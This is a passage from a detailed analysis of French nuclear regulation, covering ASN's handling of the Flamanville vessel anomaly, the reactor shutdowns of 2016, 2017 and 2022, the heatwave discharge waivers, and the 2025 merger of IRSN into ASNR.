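Testing the toughness of the domes that EDF intended to use would have meant cutting them up, so Areva tested similar domes made in the same way. Laboratories outside the Areva group did most of the testing. The results apply to the Flamanville domes only if the test domes resembled them, which ASN accepted after reviewing Areva's evidence.

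Areva then calculated the stresses that changes in temperature and pressure would put on the steel, including during accidents. It still had to confirm the figures for one type of accident, in which the reactor ejects a control rod through the head.

IRSN's own calculations of the steel's strength did not contradict Areva's. ASN concluded that the steel was less tough than the design had specified, but tough enough to prevent fast fracture with the required safety margins, even if it contained the worst flaw that the inspections might have missed. It also found that Areva had broken the regulations because the domes had failed technical qualification, which requires a manufacturer to demonstrate in advance that its process will produce parts of the intended quality.

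ASN accepted the vessel on several conditions. EDF has to inspect the bottom for cracks at every complete requalification, a periodic examination and pressure test of the whole primary circuit. The inspections must be able to find cracks within 20 millimetres of either surface. EDF and Areva also had to monitor how the carbon-rich steel ages with heat. EDF could not use the closure head after 31 December 2024.

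ASN had accepted that good monitoring could partly make up for bad manufacture. Both domes had the same defect, but ASN could not confirm that the necessary inspections of the head would be possible, so it allowed the head only a limited life. It thought a few years without inspection acceptable because it knew of no mechanism by which a crack could form and grow quickly. The time limit also suited the manufacturer, which had already started on a replacement that could be ready by the end of 2024.

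While the decision was still a draft, EDF put the direct cost of replacing the head at about €100 million, excluding lost production. That is less than half a percent of the €23.7 billion that the Cour des comptes, the state's audit court, now estimates for Flamanville, and it was small compared with the cost of a new vessel. EDF still hoped to avoid the replacement. It said it would try to develop an inspection method and, if it succeeded, apply to keep the old head for longer. The minutes of a government advisory council, CSPRT (2017), record a member, Jacky Bonnemains, saying that someone had also argued in a sub-committee for postponing the replacement. ASN kept the replacement date.

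A year later ASN (2018) turned the opinion into an authorisation with the same limits. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and ASN then clarified its text on the ageing tests and on whether EDF could replace the head once the reactor had run. In November 2018 four groups, including Greenpeace France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the authorisation. The authorisation was still in force in 2023, when ASN amended it.

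### The order of December 2015

The domes had failed technical qualification, so Framatome needed an exemption. It applied under article 9 of the Ministère de l'Écologie's *Arrêté du 30 décembre 2015 relatif aux équipements sous pression nucléaires* (2015), an order on nuclear pressure equipment. The ministry issued it eight months after ASN had made the anomaly public. Laponche and Labrousse call this a cover-up that let Areva and EDF get round the rules.

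The dates make the suspicion reasonable. The Ministère du Développement durable consulted the public for three weeks in the autumn of 2015 and received five contributions, according to its *Motifs de la décision*. One critic, the member of parliament Denis Baupin, objected mainly to another part of the order, which gave manufacturers more time to comply with rules dating from 2005 (*Avis de Denis Baupin*, 2015). He pointed out that manufacturers had already had ten years, and that the 2005 rules had brought the defects in the vessel to light.

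But ASN had itself asked for an exemption, so ministers did not force it on an unwilling regulator. Two weeks after the announcement about the vessel, ASN supported a permanent power to grant exemptions case by case when a manufacturer had difficulty proving compliance, in its *Avis n° 2015-AV-0231 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 21 avril 2015* (2015). It repeated this in its *Avis n° 2015-AV-0249* (2015) and observed that the transitional arrangements of 2005 had not been sufficient.

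ASN's role can support either side. ASN knew about the vessel when it gave its views, and the vessel did turn out to need the exemption. But the framework that ASN endorsed in April came from a draft decree on hazardous products and equipment in general, which suggests that nobody designed it for Flamanville. The date of the clause's first draft would help to settle this. If officials wrote it before the test results arrived at the end of 2014, they cannot have had those results in mind.

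"Circumvent" is too strong a word. The order gave ASN the power to approve or reject the vessel and to attach conditions. It did not declare the vessel compliant or let ministers exempt it. But it did make lawful approval possible, which helped the state as owner of both companies.

### What became of the 2024 deadline

When ASN set the deadline, EDF planned to start the reactor in autumn 2019, which would have given the old head several years of use. By 2023 EDF expected to start it in early 2024, and Framatome asked to keep the head until the first scheduled outage. ASN agreed in May 2023, replacing the fixed date with the outage for the reactor's first complete requalification.

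ASN's *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 16 mai 2023* (2023) gives the reasons. The original date would have forced EDF to interrupt the reactor's first operating cycle, possibly during its start-up tests. An extra shutdown and restart would also have carried some risk and exposed workers to more radiation. The head would be in use for about 18 months, less than the roughly four years ASN had been prepared to accept in 2018.

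This argument is sound but incomplete. If the danger comes from cracks that might grow in service, the time the old head spends in service matters more than the date it is replaced. But EDF could also have fitted the new head before starting the reactor, which would have exposed workers to less radiation and kept the old head from becoming radioactive waste. ASN acknowledged both points, estimated that a replacement before start-up would delay the reactor by about a year, and concluded that the "particular difficulty" that had justified the original exemption still existed. It added that EDF would have to reconsider if the project suffered another long delay.

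Framatome was to deliver the new head at the end of summer 2024 (ASN, 2023). EDF loaded the fuel that May. According to Laponche and Labrousse, some people had called for a postponement until the head was ready. The two writers thought this would take only a few months and that EDF refused for political reasons. Neither they nor ASN, which estimated a year, explain how they reached their figures.

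The new head reached Flamanville in June 2026, and EDF plans to install it during the outage that began on 26 September 2026. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* puts the outage's length at 350 days. Before the outage, EDF asked ASNR to let it postpone some other checks on pressure equipment, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Réacteur nucléaire EPR de Flamanville*, but the vessel inspection and the new head were to stay in the programme. When the outage began, the old head had been in use for about two years since the reactor's first chain reaction, six months longer than ASN had expected in 2023 but well short of the four years it had originally accepted. EDF could not choose the timing freely, because the outage had to begin within 30 months of fuel loading.

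### Did ASN yield?

Laponche (2018) urged ASN to cancel its draft authorisation. Engineers may disregard the possibility that a vessel will rupture, he argued, only if its manufacture is beyond reproach. ASN had itself found that the manufacture was not, so in his view it should have rejected the parts. Instead, it accepted tests and calculations in place of the quality that Areva had promised. In his account, ASN gave in because the vessel was already in its pit and billions of euros depended on it, and the engineers were left to find reasons for accepting it.

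The other reading is that ASN asked whether this vessel could break, got a well-supported answer, and made EDF pay to replace the part it could not check. Several facts favour this reading. ASN accepted the outline of the test programme in December 2015, before it had the full results and more than a year before the Commission made any funding conditional on them. In 2016 it sent Areva back for more evidence, even though the company badly needed a quick answer. IRSN checked the calculations independently. ASN also kept the 2024 limit in both 2017 and 2018, although EDF hoped to avoid it.

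The technical reading fits these facts better, but the vessel was already installed, and that still influenced the outcome. ASN acknowledged this fairly openly in 2023, when it counted a year's delay among the grounds for keeping the exemption. Under this system, a manufacturer has to show that a defective part is safe enough, which is a question for engineers, but the difficulty of replacing the part also helps to justify keeping it. This gives companies a reason to install parts before testing them. Areva and EDF benefited from this, though they may not have planned to.

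ASN's internal papers from the first half of 2017 would be the best evidence on whether it yielded to pressure. If its staff set the safety margins before they saw the results and then kept to them, the charge mostly fails. The charge would be much more convincing if the margins shrank between the requests of September 2016 and the report of June 2017, or if experts at ASN or IRSN objected and were overruled. Records of what ministers and their advisers told the commissioners before 28 June would also help.

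It would also help to know how ASN would have treated an identical dome still on the factory floor. If it had rejected that dome and kept the one at Flamanville, the difference would show how much its decision depended on the dome already being installed. The closest comparison is between the two domes at Flamanville, but it can't settle the question, because the dome that EDF could not inspect was also the one it could replace. If EDF had been unable to inspect the bottom dome either, the same reasoning would have required it to remove the whole vessel within a few years, but ASN never had to decide whether to order that.

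## Orders to stop reactors when electricity was short: 2016, 2017 and 2022

The Flamanville reactor had not yet produced electricity when ASN ruled on its vessel, so a refusal would have cost money without cutting anyone's supply. Stopping a working reactor is harder because many French homes have electric heating, and if a reactor shuts down in a cold week, the grid operator RTE has to replace its power at once. ASN made EDF stop reactors for checks in the autumn of 2016, and in September 2017 it shut a whole plant. From late 2021, as a European energy crisis deepened, EDF began stopping reactors itself.

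### The carbon checks of 2016

After the discovery at Flamanville, ASN told EDF to look for the same excess of carbon in reactors that were already running. EDF found it in steam generators, where hot water from the core boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The suspect part was the thick steel bowl at the bottom, which holds the reactor's own pressurised water. The safety case assumes that this bowl, like the reactor vessel, will not break. Some of the bowls came from Areva's forge at Le Creusot and others from Japan Casting and Forging Corporation. ASN (2017) counted 18 reactors that might have the problem.

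In April 2016 ASN asked EDF to justify keeping these steam generators in service and to measure their carbon during outages. EDF argued that the bowls it had not yet measured would resemble the ones it had measured. Then the Japanese-made bowls at Tricastin 1 and 3 turned out to contain more carbon than EDF had predicted. Nobody could explain why, and ASN stopped relying on EDF's argument.

ASN's *Décision no 2016-DC-0572 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 18 octobre 2016* (2016) required EDF to check five reactors within three months: Fessenheim 1, Tricastin 2 and 4, Gravelines 4 and Civaux 1. EDF could not wait for their next refuelling and needed ASN's consent to restart them. ASN had given EDF 72 hours to comment on the plan. EDF replied the day before the order that it would meet the deadline, so it agreed only after it knew that ASN intended to act.

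Pierre-Franck Chevet, then ASN's chairman, later told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that the total was twelve reactors (Assemblée nationale, *Audition M. Pierre-Franck Chevet, président de l’autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN)*, 2018). The October order names only five. EDF probably checked the others during outages already under way or planned, as ASN had asked in April. ASN required all the checks, but it did not order twelve running reactors to shut down.

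On the day of the order, IRSN (2016) advised that the stopped reactors could restart if the new measurements did not contradict EDF's assumptions. According to EDF (2017), the company checked all 20 bowls from Le Creusot and sent ASN a file like the one for the Flamanville domes, and the reactors could then restart. It also began several years of tests on spare parts, hoping to show that its calculations had been too cautious.

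ASN let reactors return to service with steel that was weaker than expected and, by its own account, with smaller mechanical margins than EDF had first calculated, though it did not formally relax any safety rule. IRSN had recommended that EDF strengthen its precautions when running the affected reactors.

Ministers had little visible role. In a written answer to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government discussed a reactor shut because of an anomaly in one of its steam generators. It repeated Areva's conclusion that the anomaly was harmless, but said that further analysis had to confirm this and that the reactor would stay shut until the suspension ended. Repeating the manufacturer's opinion could have put some pressure on ASN, but the government did not ask for an early restart in its answer.

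### The records at Le Creusot

ASN also asked Areva to audit the quality of its past production. *La Gazette nucléaire*, the newsletter of a group of scientists critical of the industry, dates the discovery of "barred" files at Le Creusot to March 2016. These were manufacturing files that the forge had marked with bars and treated separately. *Gazette 281* reports that the reviewers found 428 of them among 9,250 files, and that 269 concerned nuclear parts.

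Chevet told the inquiry that the audit had found suspect cases that might amount to falsification, and that someone had concealed defects in some parts. Areva then started rereading the records for everything the forge had made over more than fifty years, which came to over two million pages. The work was about half done in February 2018. Chevet expected to follow it with physical checks on selected parts, in case the readers had missed a forgery.

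In September 2017 ASN made the review of these files compulsory for components in EDF's reactors. In one of the first reviews, ASN examined discrepancies in the files for Le Creusot parts at Paluel 4 and found no reason to take any of the parts out of service, according to La Gazette nucléaire. Chevet said a few cases elsewhere had raised safety questions, which the companies had dealt with.

Tests on steel for the Flamanville vessel gave bad results, and the search for an explanation led to the audit. ASN had not discovered the problem by reading the records. An inspector who checks a well-forged certificate will usually find it in order, and Chevet said it took an expert to suspect a falsification from a single document. ASN therefore relied on a state-owned manufacturer to keep honest records until the steel was tested.

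ASN still depended on state-owned companies afterwards. Areva reread the files, EDF supervised Areva, and ASN inspected both companies' work. With about 500 staff, plus 500 experts at IRSN, ASN could hardly have read two million pages itself. Chevet wanted about ten more posts to detect fraud.

State ownership did not create this dependence. Some of the records were decades older than Areva, and a private forge has as much reason as a state-owned one to hide a bad casting. But the government, as owner, had a motive not to look for problems, and it was ASN that requested the audit.

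A company can also keep a regulator uninformed without forging anything. At the same hearing, deputies asked about faulty welds on steam pipes at Flamanville. EDF's project team had detected the problem in 2015, but ASN learned of it only at the end of 2016. The pipes had to meet an exceptional standard because the safety case assumed they could not break, and nobody had passed part of that standard on to the suppliers. EDF said this had no effect on safety, but Chevet said he was very far from being able to confirm that.

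Le Creusot resumed production in January 2018 with ASN's agreement, after a year and a half of changes. ASN kept it under reinforced surveillance.

### Tricastin, September 2017

The Tricastin plant in south-eastern France has four 900-megawatt reactors beside the Donzère-Mondragon canal. An embankment keeps the canal from flooding the site. ASN had required EDF to find out what the embankment was made of and whether it had any local weak spots. EDF sent in the results of its ground surveys in June 2017, and on 18 August it formally reported that a 400-metre stretch might give way in an earthquake.

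According to EDF, the embankment would survive the strongest earthquake likely to occur in about a thousand years, judging from the historical record, but might not survive an earthquake half a magnitude stronger. French nuclear installations have to withstand the stronger earthquake, according to IRSN (2017). If the embankment failed, the flood could cause the fuel in all four reactors to melt and make it very difficult for emergency teams to work.

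ASN's commissioners questioned EDF on 26 September. EDF proposed to protect the site with large bags of fill while it prepared to strengthen the embankment. ASN decided that the bags would not remove the danger in the short term. The next day, ASN's *Décision n° 2017-DC-0606 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 27 septembre 2017* (2017) ordered EDF to stop all four reactors as quickly as safety allowed. EDF could restart them only with ASN's consent and after showing that the embankment would withstand the stronger earthquake.

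EDF publicly objected that it "does not share the view that the four reactors need to be shut down" during the work, but said it would comply without undue delay, according to Industrial Info's *EDF Forced to Shut Tricastin Nuclear Power Plant in France*. Its position had some merit. Even the thousand-year earthquake had only about a one in five thousand chance of occurring during a ten-week repair, and the embankment was supposed to survive it. But ASN was weighing a small probability against four simultaneous meltdowns, and EDF had promised in its safety case that the site could withstand the stronger earthquake.

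The reactors ran for forty days after EDF reported the weakness, even though the embankment was no safer in August than in late September. ASN may have needed the time to check EDF's findings, but if the danger justified an immediate stop, the delay is hard to explain to people living nearby.

Areva ran chemical and uranium plants on the same site, and the commissioners questioned it on the same day as EDF. ASN required Areva to improve the systems for containing a chemical release before restarting one of these plants, Comurhex 1, which was already shut. ASN's *Insufficient seismic resistance of a part of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment* (2017) announced the measures against both state-owned companies together. Areva got permission in October to restart Comurhex 1.

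EDF surveyed and strengthened the embankment in about ten weeks. IRSN then checked that it would withstand an earthquake of the required severity. Small landslips might still need repair afterwards, so EDF stationed equipment nearby. On 5 December, ASN (2017) announced that EDF could restart reactors 2, 3 and 4. Reactor 1 stayed off because EDF wanted to do maintenance on it. In 2019 ASN ordered further reinforcement and monitoring, according to NucNet's *Regulator orders additional work on protective dyke* (2019).

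ASN did not relax the earthquake standard to get Tricastin running again before winter, and it did not rely on a minister. The order cites EDF's letters, the technical rules and the law, but no letter from the government. Chevet told the inquiry that in a serious case ASN could have an installation stopped "sans rien demander à personne" (without asking anyone). He said EDF had disagreed about Tricastin, but the reactors had still stopped.

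### Lost revenue and the largest fine

A stop like this costs EDF far more than a fine. A 900-megawatt reactor at full power for 30 days produces

900 MW × 24 hours × 30 days = 648,000 MWh.

At €42 per megawatt-hour, the regulated price under discussion at the 2011 hearing, EDF would lose about €27.2 million in revenue. Prices were much higher in August 2022, close to record levels according to Bloomberg's *EDF Gets Waiver to Keep Nuclear Plants Online in Hot Weather* (2022), so the table also includes an illustrative crisis price of €300.

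The comparison depends on the date because ASN could not fine EDF in 2016 and 2017, before its sanctions committee was in place. The table uses €10 million as the largest fine the committee can impose, which is the environmental code's ceiling for a breach at a nuclear installation.

| Power price per MWh | Revenue lost in a day | Revenue lost in 30 days | Time for the loss to reach €10 million |
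|---|---|---|---|
| €42 | €0.9 million | €27.2 million | 11 days |
| €300 | €6.5 million | €194.4 million | 37 hours |

EDF's lost profit could be lower or higher than its lost revenue. It saves a little fuel when a reactor is off, but if it has already sold the power, it must buy replacement electricity, perhaps at a higher price. The calculation also assumes that the reactor would otherwise have run at full power all month. On the same assumptions and at the €42 price, the ten-week stop at Tricastin would have cost EDF about €250 million in revenue across the four reactors. The real figure was probably lower, since EDF had planned maintenance outages at all four for 2017 and 2018.

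A company that compared only these sums would rather pay the maximum fine than stop one reactor for two weeks. ASN's influence over EDF therefore depends mainly on its power to stop reactors. Pompili (2018), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur la sûreté*, described ASN's sanction powers as recently strengthened but little used.

### The corrosion stops of 2021 and 2022

In autumn 2021, EDF inspected pipes at Civaux 1 with ultrasound during the reactor's ten-yearly overhaul. The signals did not match the kind of damage it was looking for, so it cut out the pipes and sent them to its laboratory. The laboratory found stress corrosion, a slow cracking that depends on the metal, the chemistry of the water and the mechanical strain on the pipe. Some cracks ran all the way round the pipe and were five or six millimetres deep in steel three centimetres thick.

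The pipes carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. No valve separates the cracked section from the primary circuit, so the operators could not isolate the leak if that section broke.

Cédric Lewandowski, who was in charge of EDF's reactors, told a parliamentary hearing in October 2022 what EDF did next (OPECST, *Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte*, 2022). EDF immediately stopped Civaux 2, where it found similar defects, and then the two reactors of the same design at Chooz. Penly 1, a different model, also had a crack. EDF then reread ten years of inspection results and stopped seven more reactors, bringing the total to twelve of its 56. Other reactors were off for ordinary maintenance.

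ASN had not ordered any of these stops. Bernard Doroszczuk, who had succeeded Chevet as chairman, told the hearing that the problem was serious and that EDF had treated it that way. Some cracks reached a quarter of the pipe's thickness, and they would not have had to grow much more to cause a break if the emergency system came on. ASN's annual report for 2022 says that EDF "acted as a responsible licensee".

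The law also shaped EDF's choices. Lewandowski said that under a 1999 order, EDF could keep pipes with such defects in service only after a long technical review. Cutting them out and replacing them was the fastest way to return the reactors to service. He called the winter shutdowns difficult but necessary.

ASN's main decision was about the inspection programme. It had found EDF's first analysis, in February 2022, insufficient and asked for a deeper one. EDF submitted a full programme on 13 July. It proposed to inspect every reactor by 2025, starting with the most vulnerable pipes, and to use a new ultrasound method that could measure a crack's depth without cutting the pipe.

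On 26 July ASN judged the programme appropriate, in a letter titled *Découverte de fissures de corrosion sous contrainte sur plusieurs réacteurs du parc* (2022). It objected to one date in EDF's plan, the 2024 check of Belleville 2, which it considered too late for a reactor of a vulnerable type. It also doubted EDF's claim that cracks would grow by no more than half a millimetre a year, because the models were very sensitive to their assumptions. One crack at Civaux was 6.48 millimetres deep, deeper than any that EDF's strength calculations for that design had covered.

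Approving the programme meant letting vulnerable reactors run until their turn came. In the meantime, EDF had to limit sudden changes in pressure and temperature that might strain a crack, and to detect leaks early. IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les reacteurs EDF* (2022) says IRSN's review led EDF to tighten these measures, for example by requiring every fire detector to be available after a scheduled outage. ASN inspected how plants applied the measures and found some departures.

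The energy crisis was most likely to affect ASN's judgement when EDF wanted to restart a reactor before winter. The rules allowed EDF to ask to restart a reactor with known cracks, and ASN confirmed in November, in *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2022), that it would examine such requests. At Cattenom 1, however, ASN required EDF to repair two welds before restarting the reactor, according to a notice of 3 November reproduced by the anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire (2022). Europe was then about to enter its first winter without most of its Russian gas.

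EDF's repair capacity limited how quickly the reactors could return to service. Lewandowski wished there had been more specialist contractors, and EDF brought in welders from North America and ordered parts from Italy. By late October it had finished six of ten repair jobs and expected to meet RTE's winter targets. The following year, EDF extended the inspections to pipes it considered less vulnerable, a strategy that ASN also judged appropriate in *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2023).

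### The hot-water waivers

ASN relaxed rules in the summer of 2022, but most of them protected rivers rather than reactors. Plants on the Rhône and the Garonne return their cooling water to the river warmer than they took it. ASN limits the warming, and often the river's temperature downstream, to protect fish and other life. To stay within these limits in a heatwave, EDF has to reduce the plants' power or stop them. If RTE needs the electricity, EDF can switch several plants to a second, looser set of limits without asking ASN. To exceed those, EDF needs a waiver, which ASN may grant only in exceptional circumstances and for reasons of public necessity.

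EDF asked for the first waiver on 12 July, for the Blayais, Saint-Alban and Golfech plants, and completed its request the next day. On 13 July the energy ministry confirmed in writing that the grid needed the plants, and ASN decided the same day. EDF had asked for a waiver until 8 August. ASN's *Décision n° 2022-DC-0728 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 13 juillet 2022* (2022) granted one until 24 July at the latest, and only when RTE required a plant to stay on. Further decisions added Bugey and extended the period to 7 August, which gave EDF nearly all the time it had requested.

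The August waiver was broader. EDF applied on 3 August for five plants, now including Tricastin. On 4 August the ministry wrote that keeping them running was a public necessity, both for the grid and to save gas and reservoir water for the winter. ASN again decided the same day, in its *Décision n° 2022-DC-0739 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 4 août 2022* (2022). This waiver ran until 11 September and was no longer limited to the hours when RTE needed a plant, so the government's energy policy was now a sufficient reason for it.

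EDF had to monitor the rivers more closely, report temperatures and any effects on wildlife every day, and submit a review by 31 October. Officials responsible for water and wildlife had asked for the extra monitoring. The waivers took effect only after official approval, and according to EDF (2022), both ASN and the energy ministry granted them.

The new limits were not simply higher, as these summer figures from ASN's *Rejets thermiques des centrales nucléaires* show. Each cell gives the permitted warming, then the maximum temperature downstream.

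| Plant | Normal limits | Limits when RTE needs the plant | August waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugey | 5 °C; 26 °C | 1 °C; 27 °C | 5 °C and 28.5 °C at low river flow; otherwise 3 °C with no maximum |
| Tricastin | 4 °C, or 6 °C at low flow; 28 °C | 3 °C; 29 °C | 4 °C and 30 °C at low flow; otherwise 3 °C with no maximum |
| Saint-Alban | 3 °C; 28 °C | no warming limit; 29 °C | 3 °C; no maximum |
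| Golfech | 1.25 °C; 28 °C | 1.25 °C; 30 °C | 0.3 °C; no maximum |

At Golfech, for example, the plant could keep running no matter how hot the Garonne was upstream, as long as the plant added almost no heat to the river.

EDF used the waivers for a combined 24 days: nine at Tricastin, eight at Bugey, six at Golfech and one at Saint-Alban. It never needed the waiver for Blayais. EDF estimated that the waivers saved 0.2 terawatt-hours of electricity, about what one 900-megawatt reactor produces in nine days.

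ASN wrote in its annual report that the first monitoring results showed no effect on the rivers. But in a later review it reported fewer fish downstream of Bugey than upstream during the heatwave, the reverse of the usual pattern, although numbers had recovered by the autumn. At Saint-Alban, a difference among the youngest fish persisted into the autumn, and ASN could not yet tell whether the plant had caused it. ASN warned that changing the limits could not be the only response to a warming climate.

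Another temporary change that summer was more closely related to reactor safety than the waivers for river discharges. In June, high temperatures around some valves inside the Cattenom 2 reactor building led to an unplanned shutdown. From 19 July to 20 September, ASN let EDF use different temperature thresholds for declaring this kind of event, according to CLI de Cattenom's *Impacts de la canicule et la sécheresse* (2022), a presentation to the local information committee. The change did not permit EDF to run the reactor with a broken safety system.

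### Constraint, or consent and spare capacity?

The Tricastin case is the strongest evidence that ASN could constrain EDF. EDF proposed a cheaper solution, but ASN rejected it, and four reactors stopped even though EDF had said it disagreed.

EDF's consent explains less about the 2016 and 2022 shutdowns than it first appears to. In October 2016 EDF agreed to a deadline that ASN had already told it to expect. In 2022 EDF stopped the reactors itself, but it knew it could not lawfully keep cracked pipes in service without ASN's review. A company in that position may act early to keep some control over the timing. It may also believe the reactors are unsafe, and EDF's quick decision to stop Civaux 2 and both Chooz reactors suggests that it did.

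The argument about spare capacity is harder to answer. ASN stopped the four Tricastin reactors, about 7% of the fleet, in early autumn and let three restart before the coldest weeks. In the 2016 order, ASN gave EDF three months, which allowed it to spread the outages. ASN did not cite electricity supply in the order as a reason for that deadline, but its correspondence with RTE and the ministry before 18 October would show whether anyone had discussed it.

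In 2022 France had much less spare electricity, and ASN never had to order EDF to stop a reactor that the grid needed. It approved continued operation at vulnerable plants, with precautions and a schedule that EDF had largely proposed. Its technical reasons may have been good, and it might have made the same choice had power been plentiful. The repairs at Cattenom 1 show that ASN could still refuse an early restart, though that case involved only one reactor and two welds.

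The river waivers show how quickly ASN accepted a ministry's claim of public necessity when the law allowed it. The law allows no such waiver when there is grave and imminent danger at a reactor, and ASN can then act without a minister's approval. But ASN has not had to use that power against an unwilling EDF in a winter when RTE was warning of blackouts.

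## The reorganisation of the regulator, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, while EDF was still dealing with its cracked pipes, the government announced that it wanted to abolish IRSN, the public institute that checked EDF's calculations for ASN, and move its safety experts into ASN. The government was also planning a new series of reactors, the EPR 2, and buying out the last private shareholders of EDF, which was to build them. It was therefore redesigning the regulator that would assess the reactors' safety while becoming the sole owner of their builder.

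### Two attempts in parliament

The government first added the merger to a bill on speeding up reactor construction that parliament was already debating. It had lost its absolute majority in the Assemblée nationale in 2022, and the deputies rejected the merger in spring 2023.

Jean-Luc Fugit, a deputy, and Stéphane Piednoir, a senator, then examined how a reorganisation would affect research and safety. Their report for OPECST, parliament's science and technology office, was *Les conséquences d’une éventuelle réorganisation de l’ASN et de l’IRSN* (2023). Piednoir later recalled, in OPECST's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur* (2025), that they had insisted on keeping expert assessment separate from decisions and on having the authority publish both. They had also asked for a scientific council and firm rules on ethics.

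The government's second attempt became the law of 21 May 2024. Its full title presents the reform as an answer to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. The Sénat added a clause requiring the new authority, ASNR, to present its draft internal rules to OPECST, although the government was very reluctant. The Assemblée nationale removed the clause, but a joint committee of the two houses restored it.

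That left seven months to prepare, and the President's dissolution of the Assemblée nationale in June used up some of them. Staff representative bodies at ASN and IRSN gave two unfavourable opinions on the planned organisation, and in one of them requested a year's delay. IRSN's director general said that more time would help, and ASN's chairman admitted that the timetable was tight. The merger went ahead on 1 January 2025 in a minimal form, with the old departments side by side and their procedures unchanged. IRSN's defence experts moved to the armed forces ministry. Its business of making and reading radiation badges went to the CEA, although the CEA had not particularly sought it.

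### How IRSN's opinions worked as a check

When EDF submitted a difficult file, staff at ASN and IRSN together drew up a list of safety questions. IRSN's engineers examined the file and wrote an opinion. On the hardest files, ASN also consulted a standing group of outside experts. ASN's staff then also considered factors such as feasibility, priority and timing, and prepared the decision for the commissioners. IRSN wrote 200 to 300 opinions a year.

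Before the merger, IRSN's opinions on ASN's files normally came out before ASN decided, so ASN could disagree with IRSN but usually had to do so in public. If ASN asked less of EDF than IRSN had recommended, a deputy or a local committee could see the difference and demand a reason. Publication also gave ASN some protection from the government, because a minister who wanted a more lenient decision would have had to explain away a published opinion.

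IRSN's second opinion was only a partial check on ASN's decisions. ASN took many decisions without asking IRSN, and in many others it simply applied IRSN's opinion. IRSN was also closer to the government than ASN was. According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, five ministries supervised it, including those for energy and defence. Some of the five were among the ministries with the most to lose from a shutdown.

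### The arguments for and against the merger

The government argued that a single authority would review files faster, pool scarce specialists and communicate consistently. These arguments had some force in 2023, when EDF was preparing to build new reactors and extend the lives of the old ones, and start-ups were proposing small reactors of unfamiliar designs. Pierre-Marie Abadie, ASNR's first chairman, gave the example of specialists in human and organisational factors, who are too few to divide between separate units. He also thought that publishing a series of opinions over several months without explanation had confused the public.

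Abadie's best argument was that an independent authority can tell parliament directly when it is short of money, whereas a public institute has to accept what its ministries decide. The merger removed several hundred safety experts from the control of five ministries, which is a real gain for a regulator exposed to the state's conflict of interest as owner.

Critics replied that the experts would now work for the body whose decisions they were supposed to inform. The trade union federation CGT argues in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that nobody who takes a decision should control the risk assessment that precedes it. The deputy Maxime Laisney said that the old system had proved itself. A defender of IRSN, giving evidence to the Assemblée nationale in autumn 2024, cited favourable reports by the audit court and by the council that evaluates French research.

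The critics also worried that cost and schedule would influence assessments. The deputy Julie Laernoes pointed out to Abadie that many of the specialists believed an expert should not have to take account of all the constraints on a decision. If the same managers are responsible for the assessment and the deadline, an engineer with an awkward doubt has a reason to leave it out, even if nobody orders it.

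Both sides had identified a real danger. The merger reduced the ministries' influence over the experts and increased the regulator's. To judge which change matters more, one would need to know how often a published IRSN opinion had made ASN stricter, and how much time the two bodies had lost passing files back and forth. The first would be hard to establish, but the second should be possible to calculate from the dates on the files.

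### What the new rules keep separate

The 2024 law left the details to ASNR's internal rules, which Abadie presented to OPECST on 16 January 2025. ASNR separates expertise from decision file by file. One person leads the technical assessment and another coordinates the preparation of the decision, but the two may belong to the same department and could swap roles on the next file.

Laisney asked why the rules did not put experts and decision-makers in different units under different managers. Abadie answered that he did not want to seal them off from each other, since both were engineers with the same skills and had to talk throughout a review. Senator Daniel Salmon objected to a rule that makes experts consult their colleagues before they open an assessment on their own initiative. He feared that this would stifle some questions, and said that conflict could be healthy. Olivier Dubois, a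 commissioner who had worked at IRSN, replied that the experts could go ahead anyway if the disagreement persisted.

Dubois's answer matters because it lets experts bypass a manager who would rather not ask. But they would have to use it against colleagues on whom their careers may depend, whereas an IRSN engineer who disagreed with ASN worked for a different employer.

ASNR now normally publishes the experts' opinion together with the decision, which is also a change. Abadie said this would let readers follow the whole reasoning at once, and he promised exceptions for long reviews. For Cigéo, the planned deep repository for radioactive waste, the opinions came out at the end of each of three stages. Several members of OPECST wanted a deadline for publishing opinions that do not lead to a decision. Abadie did not object to a deadline but would not put it in the internal rules, which are difficult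 to amend.

Readers can still compare the opinion with the decision, so ASNR cannot easily hide a disagreement, but they can no longer use the opinion before the decision is final. The reform may also affect what experts write. An opinion is more likely to be softened to match the decision if ASNR publishes the two together than if another institution publishes the opinion months earlier. Researchers could test this by counting how often ASNR's commissioners reject its experts' recommendations and comparing the result with the years before 2025.

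### The appointment of Pierre-Marie Abadie

President Emmanuel Macron proposed Abadie as chairman on 27 May 2024, six days after the date of the law. Laernoes, who reported on the nomination for the Assemblée nationale's sustainable development committee, sent Abadie 24 questions. Laernoes and Abadie's *Questionnaire de Mme Julie Laernoes* (2024) contains his replies.

Abadie described a career "au croisement du régalien et de l'industrie" (where the state's sovereign functions meet industry). He began by monitoring hazardous industrial sites, then worked at the Treasury and advised the defence minister on the arms industry. He was director of energy at the ministry from 2007 to 2014 and then ran Andra, the radioactive waste agency. He had never worked for ASN or IRSN, which he thought would help him arbitrate between them.

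Most of the controversy concerned Andra, which had applied to build Cigéo while Abadie was in charge. He promised to take no part in discussions or decisions about Andra's installations. Commissioners usually stand aside from their former employer's business for three years, but for Cigéo he extended this to his whole six-year term. He estimated that Andra accounted for only a few per cent of ASN's and IRSN's work. When he stands aside, the other four commissioners decide, and they postpone the question if they split evenly.

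This is a reasonable answer to the problem of Cigéo, but it does not address his seven years as director of energy, when he worked for the part of the state that promotes and plans nuclear power. He held that post when the French bid in Abu Dhabi failed and when Roussely proposed to rein in ASN. Nothing in his answers suggests that he would favour EDF, and he had left the ministry ten years earlier. But no recusal rule could deal with this part of his career, since nearly everything ASNR does affects energy policy.

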